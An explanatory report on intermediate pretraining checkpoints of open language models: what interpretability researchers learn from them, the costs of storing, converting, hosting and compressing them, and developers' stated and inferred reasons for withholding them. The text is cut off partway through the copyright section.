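# Why few open language models publish their intermediate pretraining checkpoints, and which multilingual ones do

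## What a pretraining checkpoint is and what interpretability researchers learn from it

A pretraining checkpoint is a saved copy of a language model's weights from one moment of pretraining. The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how the model turns input text into predictions. Pretraining is the first and longest phase of training, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. Later phases, called post-training, turn the model into a chat assistant or another product. Training programs save checkpoints throughout pretraining, mainly so that a run can restart after a failure. Most developers who publish a model publish only the last checkpoint, but researchers who study how a model came to work as it does also need the earlier ones.

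### How pretraining proceeds

Software first cuts the documents into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model receives a sequence of tokens and, at each position, assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss measures how wrong these predictions are. It is the average of −log p over all positions, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0.

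The training program works through the collection in batches, sets of sequences that the model processes together. For each batch, it computes the gradient, which measures how a small change in each weight would change the loss. An algorithm called the optimizer then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Each such update is called a step.

The learning rate sets how far the weights move in a step, and developers usually vary it over a run. In *Accelerating the Science of Language Models*, Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues (2024) describe how they did this for the larger of the first OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI. They raised the rate over the first 5,000 steps, then lowered it in a straight line to a tenth of its peak. They then trained for another 1,000 steps while lowering the rate to zero, which improved the model's scores on text prediction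 and on standard tests. This last part of pretraining is called annealing. Developers lower the learning rate towards zero, often while switching to better data.

Annealing, or lowering the learning rate as training proceeds, makes checkpoints harder to compare, because a late checkpoint then differs from an earlier one in learning rate as well as in the amount of text it was trained on. To avoid this, Oba, Mizuki and colleagues (2026), in *SwaFlow*, held the rate constant after its initial rise in a set of models they built for research. They accepted weaker final models so that checkpoints from the same run would differ only in the data they were trained on.

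### What a saved run contains

The weights alone are enough to run a model and to study it. A researcher can load them, feed in text, and read or alter what happens inside. Resuming the training run takes more, chiefly because of the optimizer. Most developers use a version of Adam, which keeps two running averages for every weight. If g is the gradient for a weight w at the current step, then, leaving aside some small corrections, Adam computes

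m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − η · m / (√v + ε)

where η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The average m (the momentum) smooths the direction of movement, and v (the variance) scales each weight's movement to the usual size of its gradients. OLMo's settings were β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95, so the two averages reach back over roughly the last 10 and 20 steps. Nobody can recover them from the weights.

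According to *ByteCheckpoint* (Wan, Han and colleagues, 2024), ByteDance's checkpointing system saves the weights, the Adam optimizer's two averages, and a copy of the model in 32-bit precision. It also saves the step number and the states of the learning-rate schedule, the random number generator, and the data loader, which is the program that feeds in the text. Together these make up the training state, which is everything needed to restart a run exactly. According to *DataStates-LLM* (2026), a run cannot restart successfully without the optimizer's state. The optimizer's state also takes up most of the disk space, and *Anatomy of a Data Pipeline in Deep Learning Training* (2026) puts the full training state at several times the size of the weights. Engineers often use "checkpoint" for the full training state, while interpretability researchers usually mean only the weights.

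A full training state is useful for experiments as well as repairs. It lets a researcher fork a run by starting two continuations from the same point, changing one thing in one of them, and comparing the results. Oba and colleagues did this with their own models, which learn to recover tokens from noise. The models had not been trained on partly clean text, and a clean prompt made their responses harder to predict. From the state at 1.9 trillion tokens, the researchers ran one continuation with partly clean sequences and one without. With those sequences, the problem disappeared at every model size. Because the two continuations shared everything up to the fork, the added sequences are the natural explanation. Someone with only the weights could continue training on new text, but the optimizer's running averages would start empty and the place in the data would be unknown, so it would not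 be the same run.

### From steps to tokens seen

Step numbers mean little across models, because batches differ in size. The common unit is tokens seen, the amount of text on which the model has trained so far:

tokens seen = steps × sequences per batch × tokens per sequence

Pythia, a family of English models from the non-profit group EleutherAI, was trained on batches of 1,024 sequences with 2,048 tokens each, or 2,097,152 tokens per step (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, *Pythia*, 2023). Step 1,000 corresponds to about 2.1 billion tokens, and the last step, 143,000, to about 300 billion. OLMo's batches were twice as large, so its step 1,000 corresponds to about 4.2 billion tokens. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), which uses both families, loads Pythia checkpoints by step number alone, whereas the names of OLMo 2 checkpoints include both the step and the token count, so readers don't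 need to do the calculation.

The number of tokens a model has seen can include repeated text. Biderman and colleagues trained a second set of Pythia models on a version of the data without near-duplicates. That version holds 207 billion tokens, so training on the same 300 billion tokens took about one and a half passes through it. Models also split text into tokens differently, so equal token counts can represent somewhat different amounts of text.

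### Interpretability and three of its tools

Interpretability is the study of what a model has learned and why it behaves as it does, using its internal workings as well as its outputs. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and at every layer it holds a list of numbers for that token, called an activation. The tools below read or change these activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, explains how each tool works and where it can mislead.

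Researchers use probing to test whether an activation contains some piece of information. They train a small classifier, the probe, to predict a property of the input, such as a word's part of speech or the language of a sentence, from the activation. High accuracy means that the information is there, but not that later layers use it. A flexible probe can also succeed by picking up accidental patterns, so researchers train the same kind of probe on random labels for comparison. The gap between the two accuracies, called selectivity, indicates how far the result reflects the model rather than the power of the probe.

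Activation patching replaces part of a model's activity with activity from another input to test how that part affects the output. A researcher might run a model on "The capital of France is" and on "The capital of Japan is", copy one component's activation from the second run into the first, and let the first run continue. The effect is M(original) − M(patched), where M is a score such as the model's preference for "Paris" over "Tokyo". If the answer shifts towards Tokyo, the component carries information about the country that the model uses. A small effect is harder to interpret, because another component may provide the same information.

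The logit lens shows what a model would predict if it stopped partway through its layers. A model normally multiplies its last activation by a matrix W to get one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The logit lens multiplies an earlier activation h by the same matrix and lists the tokens with the highest scores in Wh. This requires no extra training, but earlier layers may hold information in a form that does not suit W. Like probing, the method also does not test whether the model uses the information it finds.

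All three tools work on any checkpoint whose weights are available, but results from one checkpoint may not hold for the next. Internal representations change as training continues, and Barez and colleagues note that a probe trained on one checkpoint loses accuracy on another. Researchers who track a property through training usually have to fit a new probe at each checkpoint or find a way to match the representations across checkpoints.

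### What the final model cannot show

A model's final weights don't record when during training they took their values. Induction heads are the standard example. An attention head moves information between positions in the text, and an induction head does this to continue repeated patterns. If B followed A earlier in a text and A appears again, the head raises the probability of B. With only the finished model, a researcher can find such a head, switch it off and measure how much worse the model performs. In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic used a series of checkpoints to determine when the heads formed. According to Barez and colleagues, the heads in those models formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. The models' ability to use earlier context improved sharply in the same window, while the overall loss showed only a small bump.

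The timing alone does not prove that the heads caused the improvement, so Olsson's group also altered the architecture to let induction work with one layer instead of two. One-layer models then gained an ability to learn from context that they otherwise never develop, and in deeper models the improvement came earlier. The group got the hypothesis from the timing, but the experiment is much better evidence of cause.

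The final checkpoint also doesn't show the order in which mechanisms formed. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), who argue in *Position* for studying training as well as the finished model, cite work in which syntax emerged before semantics, though a finished model has both. Recovering such an order requires many closely spaced checkpoints. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) sampled about 20 per model from within the first trillion tokens. Some structures also change function or disappear during training. Barez and colleagues describe induction heads that later take on a different function, and small experimental models that learn to use context and then lose the ability while their loss is still falling. An account based on the last checkpoint can therefore mistake where a structure came from, or miss one that mattered for a time.

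Checkpoints also help researchers narrow down which data produced a mechanism. If they know the order of the training data, they can rule out any text the model first saw after the mechanism appeared. Pythia's developers published tools that reconstruct each batch. They found that in their models with at least 2.8 billion parameters (weights), accuracy on a task began to correlate after step 65,000, or about 136 billion tokens, with how often the relevant terms occurred in the training data. To test whether data caused a behaviour, they retrained the last 7% and 21% of some runs with most pronouns changed to feminine ones. This reduced measured bias on a targeted benchmark.

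Researchers need a series of checkpoints to see whether a model keeps a fact after learning it. *LensLapse* (Okada, Sakai and Watanabe, 2026) applied the logit lens to 38 checkpoints of the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, using the prompt "The capital of Japan is the city of". "Tokyo" first became the top prediction at step 8,000, about 17 billion tokens into training. It lost that place for most of the period from step 12,000 to step 56,000, and its probability fell to 3.0% at step 32,000 before recovering to 8.2% at the end of training. It ranked first at only 10 of the 38 checkpoints. This is one prompt and a very small model, so the result is weak evidence about facts in general. But researchers would have missed the loss if they had only the final checkpoint, or only those at steps 8,000 and 143,000.

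### Degrees of openness, and what counts as multilingual

Whether outsiders can do such work depends on what the developer publishes. In the lecture *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) distinguishes three cases. Closed models, such as Claude and GPT, are available only through the company's own service, so outsiders cannot examine their weights. Open-weight models, such as Qwen and DeepSeek, have final weights that are free to download. Fully open models, such as Pythia and OLMo, come with their training data and code as well as their weights. Lambert treats these cases as parts of a spectrum and places Nvidia's Nemotron models between open-weight and fully open, because Nvidia releases much of their data but not all of it.

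Fully open models usually come with intermediate checkpoints. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) announces open data, code and "major intermediate checkpoints". But the formal standards for openness do not require them. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains a widely used definition of open-source software, also defines open-source AI. That definition requires code, parameters and detailed information about the data, but says only that the parameters "might include" checkpoints from key intermediate stages. LF AI & Data's *MOF Specification* (2025), a scheme for grading openness, requires developers to release the final parameters but only recommends releasing intermediate ones.

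A multilingual model is one whose developers deliberately included several languages in the training data. By this definition, a model trained on English and Chinese is multilingual, but an English model that picked up some Spanish from web pages is not, even if it can answer a question in Spanish. The distinction is necessary because nearly all large text collections contain stray foreign text, even after developers filter them by language. In their 2026 position paper, Biderman and colleagues observe that when developers disclose a model's training data, it is often at least 90% English, yet researchers commonly present findings from such models as findings about language models in general.

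Some of the most relevant models and studies focus on English by choice. The Pythia team considered multilingual data but decided against it because they did not feel qualified to judge its quality, no multilingual collection was as widely used, and they had no comparable set of tests. *Amuro & Char* (Sun and Dredze, 2024), which compared checkpoints before and after further training, used mainly English models to keep multilingual ability from confusing the results. Both decisions were reasonable for the questions those researchers asked, but they do not help answer others, such as when a model begins to represent the same meaning in the same way across languages. Studies surveyed by Barez and colleagues suggest that such cross-lingual features form later than features for individual tokens. Finding out when they form requires a series of checkpoints saved while a model was learning several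 languages.

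## What it costs to save, store and publish many checkpoints

The disk space that a series of checkpoints takes up is the product of three numbers:

total size = parameters × bytes per parameter × number of checkpoints

Most developers publish weights in a 16-bit format, which takes 2 bytes per parameter. A full training state is about seven times as large, at 14 bytes per parameter. It includes the 16-bit weights, a more precise 32-bit copy that the optimizer updates and then rounds to 16 bits for the next step (4 bytes), and Adam's two running averages (4 bytes each).

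One check on this figure is BLOOM, a multilingual model with 176 billion parameters that the BigScience collaboration trained in 2022. Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training* lists its 16-bit weights at 329 GB and a full training state at 2.3 TB, apparently in binary units (a gigabyte is 2³⁰ bytes). BigScience's public repository *bloom-optimizer-states* holds one of these states and has a listed size of 2.51 TB, which in decimal units is 14.2 bytes per parameter.

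Other setups give somewhat different totals. NVIDIA counts 12 bytes per parameter for a model with 70 billion parameters (70B): 2 for the weights, 8 for the running averages and 2 for the gradients, with no 32-bit copy. Some developers publish weights in 32-bit rather than 16-bit format, which doubles the size of the download. *ULPack* (Ashok, 2026) lists a checkpoint of the first 7B OLMo model at 27.55 GB in 32-bit format, and one of Amber, another 7B model, at 13.48 GB in 16-bit format.

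### The example of Prelude

Prelude is a multilingual model from OpenEuroLLM, a consortium that the European Union co-funds. OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B* lists 9.095 billion parameters and a planned training run of about 10 trillion tokens. The training program saves a checkpoint every 2,400 steps of 8,388,608 tokens each, or about every 20.1 billion tokens. The full run of 1,192,093 steps yields 497 checkpoints, including the one at the end.

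One set of Prelude's weights takes 18.19 GB, so 497 sets take about 9 TB. At 14 bytes per parameter, one training state takes about 127 GB and 497 of them about 63 TB. The same calculation for a smaller and a larger model gives:

| Series | Weights, one checkpoint | Weights, whole series | Training states, whole series |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B model, 200 checkpoints | 3.4 GB | 0.68 TB | 4.8 TB |
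| Prelude (9.095B), 497 checkpoints | 18.2 GB | 9.0 TB | 63 TB |
| 70B model, 500 checkpoints | 140 GB | 70 TB | 490 TB |

Developers rarely state the total size of what they have published. LLM360, a project that publishes fully open models, is an exception. It put the collection for its 65B model K2 at more than 16 TB, equivalent to about 120 copies of the model's 16-bit weights.

### The pause while a checkpoint is written

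Saving a checkpoint can pause training while the program copies the training state from the GPUs to disk. According to *Fault Tolerance*, a guide by an engineer who worked on BLOOM, the model's 384 processes together wrote a 2.3 TB state in 40 seconds, about once every three hours. Over three months, this came to about 720 saves and eight hours of waiting, or 0.37% of the training time. Storage five times slower, which is not unusual in the cloud, would have raised that share to about 2%.

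Software has since shortened the pause. According to PyTorch's *reducing checkpointing times*, the library's standard save function once took up to 30 minutes for a model with 11 billion parameters. Many machines sharing the work can save a model of up to 30 billion parameters in under 4 minutes. Programs can also write to disk in the background while the GPUs resume training, which cuts the pause to less than 30 seconds, and often to 6.

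Larger clusters fail more often, so they have to save more often and have less time for each save. MLCommons, an industry group that runs benchmarks, gives the example of a cluster of 16,000 AI chips that saves every 9.3 minutes. Each save must finish within 28 seconds to keep the overhead below 5%. With 100,000 chips, the limit falls to 4.4 seconds. Fast storage can meet that limit. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* estimates that saving Meta's 405B Llama model takes 2.5 seconds with storage that accepts 2 TB per second.

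Developers would have to accept these pauses even if nobody wanted to study the checkpoints, because they need saves to recover from interruptions. NVIDIA reports that most teams save every 15 to 30 minutes, and that Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3. Saving at that rate, a 54-day run makes between about 2,600 and 5,200 checkpoints, so a developer who wants to publish 500 can choose them from those. The exception is the first half hour of training, from which researchers may want several checkpoints.

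### Deletion and disk quotas

Few teams have enough storage to keep every checkpoint. BLOOM's training run saved eight a day, which took up about 20 TB (the guide gives the daily total as 2.6 TB, apparently by mistake), and keeping all 720 would have taken about 1.8 petabytes. A full disk can crash the run, and on some distributed file systems writes begin to fail when the disk is only 80% full.

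Training programs therefore delete old saves automatically. The example settings in Google's *Boost Training Goodput* keep only the latest 10. With a setting like this, the early checkpoints are gone before the developer prepares a release, so the developer has to decide to publish them before the run starts. A compromise is to keep or publish only some of the checkpoints. *XLM*, a training library described in a 2025 paper, can save often but retain only the checkpoints at set intervals. Oba and colleagues saved a full training state every 20 billion tokens but published 386 of them, mostly 40 billion tokens apart. Developers can also save space by making checkpoints frequently early in training and less often later.

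Academic groups often work on shared supercomputers with strict storage limits. Prelude's developers train it on Leonardo, a supercomputer at the Italian centre CINECA. According to CINECA's *File Systems and Data Management*, a project gets 1 TB of shared working space by default, which would hold seven of Prelude's training states or 54 copies of its weights. Staff can grant more on request, and a project of this size would certainly need it. Temporary space is larger, but the system deletes files there that nobody has opened for 40 days, and it may delete project files six months after a project ends. On Jean Zay, the French supercomputer where BigScience trained BLOOM, the limit for temporary files is 30 days, according to jean-zay-doc. Quotas vary widely between centres. The Swiss centre CSCS gives every user 150 TB of temporary space, enough to hold all of Prelude's training states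 twice, but it also deletes old files.

Even a small model can strain a university group's storage. For *Copy First, Translate Later*, Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7B multilingual model and saved 200 checkpoints, one every 185 million tokens. They thank the storage company FAST LTA for providing additional space. The 16-bit weights of those checkpoints would fit on a single hard drive, and the full training states would take up less than 5 TB. Such a group may still lack space on the system where its GPUs run, and a training program on a supercomputer can make little use of a drive in an office.

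### Conversion, checking and upload

A large training run spreads the model over many GPUs. Tensor parallelism splits each weight matrix into pieces, pipeline parallelism gives different layers to different GPUs, and ZeRO distributes the optimizer's running averages. The saved files are usually split the same way, so to publish a checkpoint, the developer has to join the pieces, give the matrices the names that public software uses, and write them to new files.

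OpenEuroLLM converts Prelude's checkpoints from the format used by Megatron, the training software, to the standard Hugging Face format, in files of up to 5 GB. During conversion, it also tests each checkpoint by having it complete four unfinished sentences in each of 36 languages. These 144 completions can expose a badly damaged checkpoint, but OpenEuroLLM describes them as a "smoke test, not a benchmark". For 497 checkpoints, the test would produce more than 71,000 completions. A script can generate them all, but someone has to write it and investigate any checkpoint that fails.

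Converting and uploading checkpoints can delay a release or leave it incomplete. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) published its first OLMo checkpoints, one for every 1,000 steps, before it had converted them. Users such as przvl, in *Intermediate checkpoints for HF model*, then asked for the standard format to make comparing checkpoints easier. For OLMo 2, Ai2's *OLMo* repository offers checkpoints in both the training format and the Hugging Face format, so users don't have to convert them, but this requires two sets of files. Uploading also took time. When ethanc8 requested the OLMo 2 checkpoints in *Add intermediate checkpoints?*, the reply was that they were still being uploaded.

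Checkpoints can also go missing. In *Why is there no intermediate checkpoint between 500B-1300B?*, the user siqi-zz asked about a gap in the series for the 1B OLMo model. A developer answered that the team had lost a range of data by mistake, and that re-creating the checkpoints would be fairly easy but would take "a little bit of compute". Ai2 later restarted training of another model, the 1B OLMo 2, from the original step 0 to produce more early checkpoints, according to its *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training*. Because large training runs are not perfectly repeatable, the new checkpoints may perform slightly differently from the originals. Users can measure the difference at steps 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000, for which both versions exist.

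Developers publish training states much less often than weights. BigScience uploaded BLOOM's training state only after mayank31398 asked in *Finetuning BLOOM 175-B* for the optimizer's state to continue training the model. A team member posted the state from step 95,000 and offered earlier ones to anyone who needed them.

Uploading checkpoints is slow but manageable. At a sustained one gigabit per second, Prelude's 9 TB of weights would take about 20 hours, and a 70B model's 70 TB of weights would take about six and a half days. That model's 490 TB of training states would take 45 days.

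### Hosting limits and prices

Developers usually publish open models on Hugging Face, a website where each model has a repository, a folder of files with a version history. A repository can have many branches, separately named versions of its contents. OpenEuroLLM gives every Prelude checkpoint its own branch, named after the training step, and each branch is a complete model. To load the checkpoint at about 1.05 trillion tokens, a user adds the branch name "iter_0124800" to the usual loading command.

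The site's technical limits leave room for such a series. Hugging Face's *Storage limits* recommends keeping each file under 200 GB and each repository under 100,000 files, and warns that a repository becomes slower to use after a few thousand commits (recorded changes). Prelude's weights fit into four files per checkpoint, or about 2,000 files in all.

Storage allowances are tighter. Free accounts get public storage on a "best-effort" basis, with no guaranteed amount. An earlier version of Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* gave a limit of "usually up to 5TB for impactful work". The individual paid plan, PRO, includes up to 10 TB. Team organisations get 12 TB plus 1 TB per member, and Enterprise organisations get 200 TB plus 1 TB per member. Hugging Face's *Team & Enterprise plans* also lists Enterprise Plus, which starts at 500 TB.

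Hugging Face has also sold extra public storage to paying users since February 2026, according to its *Changelog* (2026). It costs $12 per terabyte per month, or $10 per terabyte in the 50 TB package. Private storage beyond a plan's allowance starts at $18 per terabyte, so developers pay more to store checkpoints on the site if they keep them private until release.

At these prices, Prelude's weights would fit within a PRO account or a Team plan, or in a 10 TB add-on for $120 a month. Its 63 TB of training states would roughly fill a small Team plan with a 50 TB add-on for another $500 a month. An Enterprise plan would hold the weights of 500 checkpoints of a 70B model, but their training states would take up nearly all of the basic Enterprise Plus allowance.

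Hugging Face also awards storage grants for important open work whose storage needs a paid plan cannot cover. It decides case by case and asks for evidence such as downloads and citations. Intermediate checkpoints are at a disadvantage because most people who download a model want only the finished version, and a new series has no citations yet.

### How compression reduces the size

Neighbouring checkpoints contain similar numbers, so a developer can store the first in full and, for each later one, only the differences from the one before. Most differences are small, and a compression program can give the most common values the shortest codes. This compression is lossless, meaning the user recovers every weight exactly.

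Many programs calculate the differences between checkpoints with XOR, an operation that marks the positions where the old and new bits disagree. Waddington and Constantinescu (2025), in *Lossless Compression for LLM Tensor Incremental Snapshots*, combined XOR with grouping of similar bytes and a standard coding method. Their program compressed checkpoints better than the best general-purpose alternative, in about a tenth of the time. But numbers that are close in value can still have very different bits. In one 16-bit format, the number 1 and the next smaller number, about 0.9995, differ in 11 bits.

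Ashok's program, ULPack, avoids this problem by placing all the numbers that the format can represent in order and subtracting their positions:

δ = φ(x) − φ(r)

φ(x) is the position of the weight's new value, and φ(r) is the position of its value in the previous checkpoint. For 1 and its lower neighbour, the difference is one position. ULPack also uses the size of the old value to predict how many bits the difference will need, because large weights usually move by fewer positions than small ones.

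On average, ULPack reduced the checkpoints after the first to 47% of their original size for Amber, 51% for BLOOM, 64% for Pythia and 71% for the 32-bit OLMo model. Its compressed pretraining checkpoints were 2% to 9% smaller than those of the best competing program. The BLOOM test covered only one part of the model and the Amber test only three pairs of checkpoints, so those two figures are less certain than the one for Pythia, which comes from 179 pairs. This approach is unlikely to do much better, because the last bits of each weight are nearly random and hardly compress.

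Savings also depend on how far into training the checkpoints were saved and how far apart they are. For the smallest Pythia model, the compressed size fell from 84% of the original early in training to 52% at the end, as the learning rate dropped and the weights changed less. The early checkpoints that researchers most need to tell when fast changes happen are therefore the hardest to compress. When Ashok halved the distance between BLOOM checkpoints from 10,000 steps to 5,000, the average compressed size fell from 57% to 53% of the original, so twice as many checkpoints would take about 1.85 times as much space.

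If Prelude's checkpoints compressed to half their size, the weights would need about 4.5 TB instead of 9 TB, but they would be less convenient to use. To read the 250th checkpoint, a user would have to start with the first and apply 249 sets of differences, unless the developer also stored full copies at intervals. ULPack decodes 0.3 to 0.55 GB per second on one NVIDIA A10 GPU, so applying all 249 would take two to four hours. Complete branches like Prelude's take more space, but anyone can load them directly with standard software. Ashok did not test ULPack on optimizer states.

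Lossy methods save more space by giving up exact recovery. Quantising, for example, replaces each number with the nearest of a small set of values, so the file can store a short code instead of the full number. *BitSnap* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a twofold saving from quantising, with little loss of precision. *An Efficient Compression of Deep Neural Network Checkpoints Based on Prediction and Context Modeling* (Kim and Belyaev, 2025) describes a method that drops some values, quantises the rest and uses the previous checkpoint to predict the codes.

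Peng and colleagues also report a sixteenfold saving, without harm to the model's accuracy, from a method that uses a bitmask. Typically, a bitmask has one bit for each value to show whether it has changed, and the program stores only the changed values. Replacing a 16-bit number with one bit saves at most sixteenfold, so almost nothing can have changed between saves. This can be true of backups made minutes apart, but is much less likely for published checkpoints billions of tokens apart. Ashok's results fit this explanation, since ULPack reduced checkpoints from one reinforcement-learning run, in which very few weights changed, to 4% of their size, far below anything it achieved in pretraining.

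Lossy compression suits backups better than interpretability research. A compressed model can keep its test scores while its activations shift slightly, so a researcher who finds a small change between two checkpoints would have to show that compression did not cause it.

### What it costs to use the checkpoints

Researchers can study a whole series without storing all of it by downloading one checkpoint at a time, running the experiment, saving the results and deleting the weights. At one gigabit per second, a Prelude checkpoint downloads in under two and a half minutes. Computing usually costs more, because the researcher has to repeat the experiment for every checkpoint.

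How much computing this takes depends on the method. Running a model on a text takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter per token. On a GPU that sustains 100 trillion operations per second, a test on one million tokens would take about three minutes per Prelude checkpoint and about 25 hours for all 497. Activation patching takes much longer. With 1,000 pairs of 20-token prompts, patching every position in each of Prelude's 36 layers separately would require 720,000 runs of the model per checkpoint. The same GPU would need about 44 minutes for one checkpoint and 15 days for the whole series.

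Some methods also require training at every checkpoint. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that breaks a model's activations down into features, many of which people can interpret. In *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) wanted an autoencoder for each checkpoint of several small models. They started each one from the previous checkpoint's autoencoder instead of from scratch, which reduced the number of training steps to less than a twentieth. For the 154 checkpoints of a Pythia model, this would take less than 9 times the computation needed to train a single autoencoder, instead of 154 times. Even so, the largest model they studied had 1.4 billion parameters, a limit they attribute to their computing budget and the checkpoints available. Körner and colleagues, who made their own checkpoints, also left some combinations of their interventions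 untested because of the computation required.

Many studies use only some of the checkpoints in a series. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses 27 of Pythia's 154 checkpoints and 18 from the 7B OLMo 2 model. Cost may be one reason. But *What do Language Models Learn and When?* kept its sample small for consistency across model families, and its authors expected the sample to be dense enough to show the order in which models learn skills. A small sample is therefore weak evidence that researchers could not afford more.

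### Which costs matter at each size

For a 1B model, few of these costs should prevent publication. The weights of 500 checkpoints take up 1 TB, which costs $12 a month to host as an add-on, and the training states take up 7 TB. Ai2 could even repeat the start of a run to fill in missing checkpoints. The most likely obstacles are a small disk quota during training and the staff time needed to convert the checkpoints. A user with one GPU could run the patching experiment described above on 497 checkpoints in less than two days.

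Hosting the weights is still cheap for a 9B model. A 10 TB add-on costs $7,200 over five years, a small sum for a project that trains on 1,024 GPUs. Training states are harder to keep because 63 TB is far more than a default academic quota, and the files have to stay on the cluster until someone moves them. A team that plans for this from the start can avoid most of the problem by extracting the weights from each save and deleting the rest, but it can't then resume the run from those points.

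At 70B, storage is a noticeable expense, but it wouldn't stop a well-funded developer. At the $10 rate, storing 500 checkpoints would cost about $700 a month for the weights and $4,900 for the training states. BLOOM was larger still. Ashok calculates that one copy of its weights for every 1,000 steps would need about 30 TiB (33 TB), which fits in the 50 TB add-on. Five years of that add-on would cost $30,000. Training BLOOM took about a million GPU-hours, so even at only $1 per GPU-hour, the storage would cost 3% as much as the computing.

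A 70B series is harder for researchers to study. One checkpoint takes 140 GB, and the GPUs that trained BLOOM have 80 GB of memory each, so a user would need at least two of them or a newer GPU with more memory. The same number of patching runs would take about 116 GPU-days. A university group could study a few dozen of the checkpoints, or study all of them with methods that need less compute, but few groups could afford to run the full experiment on the full series.

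## Why developers who have the checkpoints often keep them

Some developers keep enough checkpoints from a run to make a useful series but publish only the final weights. They rarely explain why. Developers who have explained a delay or a gap have usually mentioned unfinished work or lost files. Commercial, legal and safety concerns are also plausible reasons, but the evidence for them is indirect.

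### What developers have said when asked

Users often ask for checkpoints in the public discussion threads that Hugging Face attaches to each model. The clearest refusal came from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes the final weights of its models. In *Intermediate Pretraining Checkpoints?*, RylanSchaeffer asked for earlier checkpoints, and DeepSeek replied, "We don't have plans for this release." It gave no reason and did not say whether it still had the files. In *Adding intermediate checkpoints?*, the same user asked the US company Together for checkpoints from before 800 billion tokens, and the thread shows no answer.

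In LAION's *Introducing OpenLM* (2023), the team presented two models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, and wrote, "We are working on releasing intermediate checkpoints." The team clearly had intermediate checkpoints, because the post gives test results for both models at several points in training. The 7B model they released was itself unfinished, having been trained on 1.25 trillion tokens, or 78% of the planned run.

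It is unclear whether the team kept this promise. As of August 2024, the main branch of the 7B model's repository, mlfoundations' *open_lm_7B_1.25T* (2023), contained only the original upload from 20 September 2023, six days before the announcement. The team may have published the checkpoints on another branch or at a later date.

Other developers published checkpoints when users asked for them. EleutherAI had already published them for other Pythia models when nthngdy, in *Intermediate checkpoints?*, asked about the 14-million-parameter model. A team member uploaded its checkpoints and apologized for the delay. Hugging Face, which develops models as well as hosting them, received a similar request for a model its data team had trained as an experiment. After przvl, in *Intermediate checkpoints*, pointed out that related models already had checkpoints, the team added one for every 2,000 steps.

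These threads are a thin record. They contain only what developers told individual users, and a company may have explained its policy elsewhere.

### Preparation time (stated by developers)

Some developers have said that they had not yet finished publishing their checkpoints. EleutherAI apologised for a delay, and the OpenLM team was still "working on" its release. Ai2 gave ethanc8 a similar answer about OLMo 2, and later confirmed that all the checkpoints from the second stage of pretraining were available.

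Preparing checkpoints for release takes time that the team could spend on its next project. The OpenLM announcement listed plans for larger models, models that handle more than text, and experiments with the training data. Stability AI had donated the computing for the first two models. Once a team like this has released its final weights, preparing the earlier checkpoints may be nobody's job, which could explain why a sincere promise to release them goes unfulfilled.

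But preparation time explains delays better than refusals. EleutherAI, a small non-profit, published checkpoints for a family of models. Hugging Face's data team met one user's request by adding branches to an existing repository. A large company that had kept the files could do the same if it considered the work worthwhile, so a shortage of staff time there mostly means that other projects have higher priority.

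### Competition (inferred)

A series of checkpoints can reveal parts of the training recipe that are hard to see in the final weights. A competitor could test each checkpoint on code, mathematics and several languages to see when each ability improved. A sudden improvement in mathematics would suggest the developer had added mathematical text at about that point. With each checkpoint's token count, the competitor could also work out how quickly the model learned and compare that with its own runs.

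Checkpoints also let a competitor take over pretraining partway through. Ai2 says it pretrained OLMo 2 in two stages, a long one on mostly web text and then a shorter one on high-quality, targeted text. Another developer could start from the last checkpoint of the first stage and run a second stage on its own data, avoiding most of the cost of pretraining. The final model is a less convenient starting point because its developer has already lowered the learning rate, and raising it again can undo some of what the last stage achieved.

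It is less certain how much a competitor would gain from the full training state. Nathan Lambert, who helped build OLMo, asked in a 2024 post on his newsletter, Interconnects, whether keeping the optimizer's running averages would make later fine-tuning more efficient, but he left the question open.

Some evidence suggests that companies guard this kind of information. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose and found them especially secretive about training data and computing. Some open-weight developers also restrict commercial use. According to Lambert's 2026 lecture, the licences for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Meta's Muse Spark Open require a separate agreement from companies that sell access to the models above a $20 million threshold.

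In Ai2's *Hello OLMo*, Databricks, which has built its own models, said that industry as well as academia would "benefit enormously" from OLMo's training details, including the intermediate checkpoints. But Databricks was a partner praising a model trained on its platform, so this is weak evidence of how much the checkpoints are worth to a competitor.

The competition argument fits some cases better than others. DeepSeek uses the MIT licence, which lets anyone modify and sell its models, so it accepts that rivals will build on its final weights. A wish to keep its data and methods secret would explain its refusal to publish intermediate checkpoints better than a wish to stop rivals from using its work. The OpenLM team published its training data, its code and test results from intermediate checkpoints, so it had little left to keep secret about how it trained its models.

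Companies can publish checkpoints, as Hugging Face has, but the models in przvl's threads were experiments for comparing datasets. A company gives up much less by releasing checkpoints of such a model than by releasing those of its main product.

### Copyright (inferred)

Checkpoints could also help someone find out whether, and when, a developer trained on a particular book. A model usually predicts text better after training on it. Suppose a researcher measures the loss on the book, L(book), and on similar text that the model cannot have seen, L(other), at two neighbouring checkpoints. The researcher can then calculate

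extra improvement = [L₁(book) − L₂(book)] − [L₁(other) − L₂(other)]

where 1 is the earlier checkpoint and 2 the later one. A large positive value suggests that the model saw the book between the two. Subtracting the improvement on similar text removes the effect of the model getting better at prediction in general.

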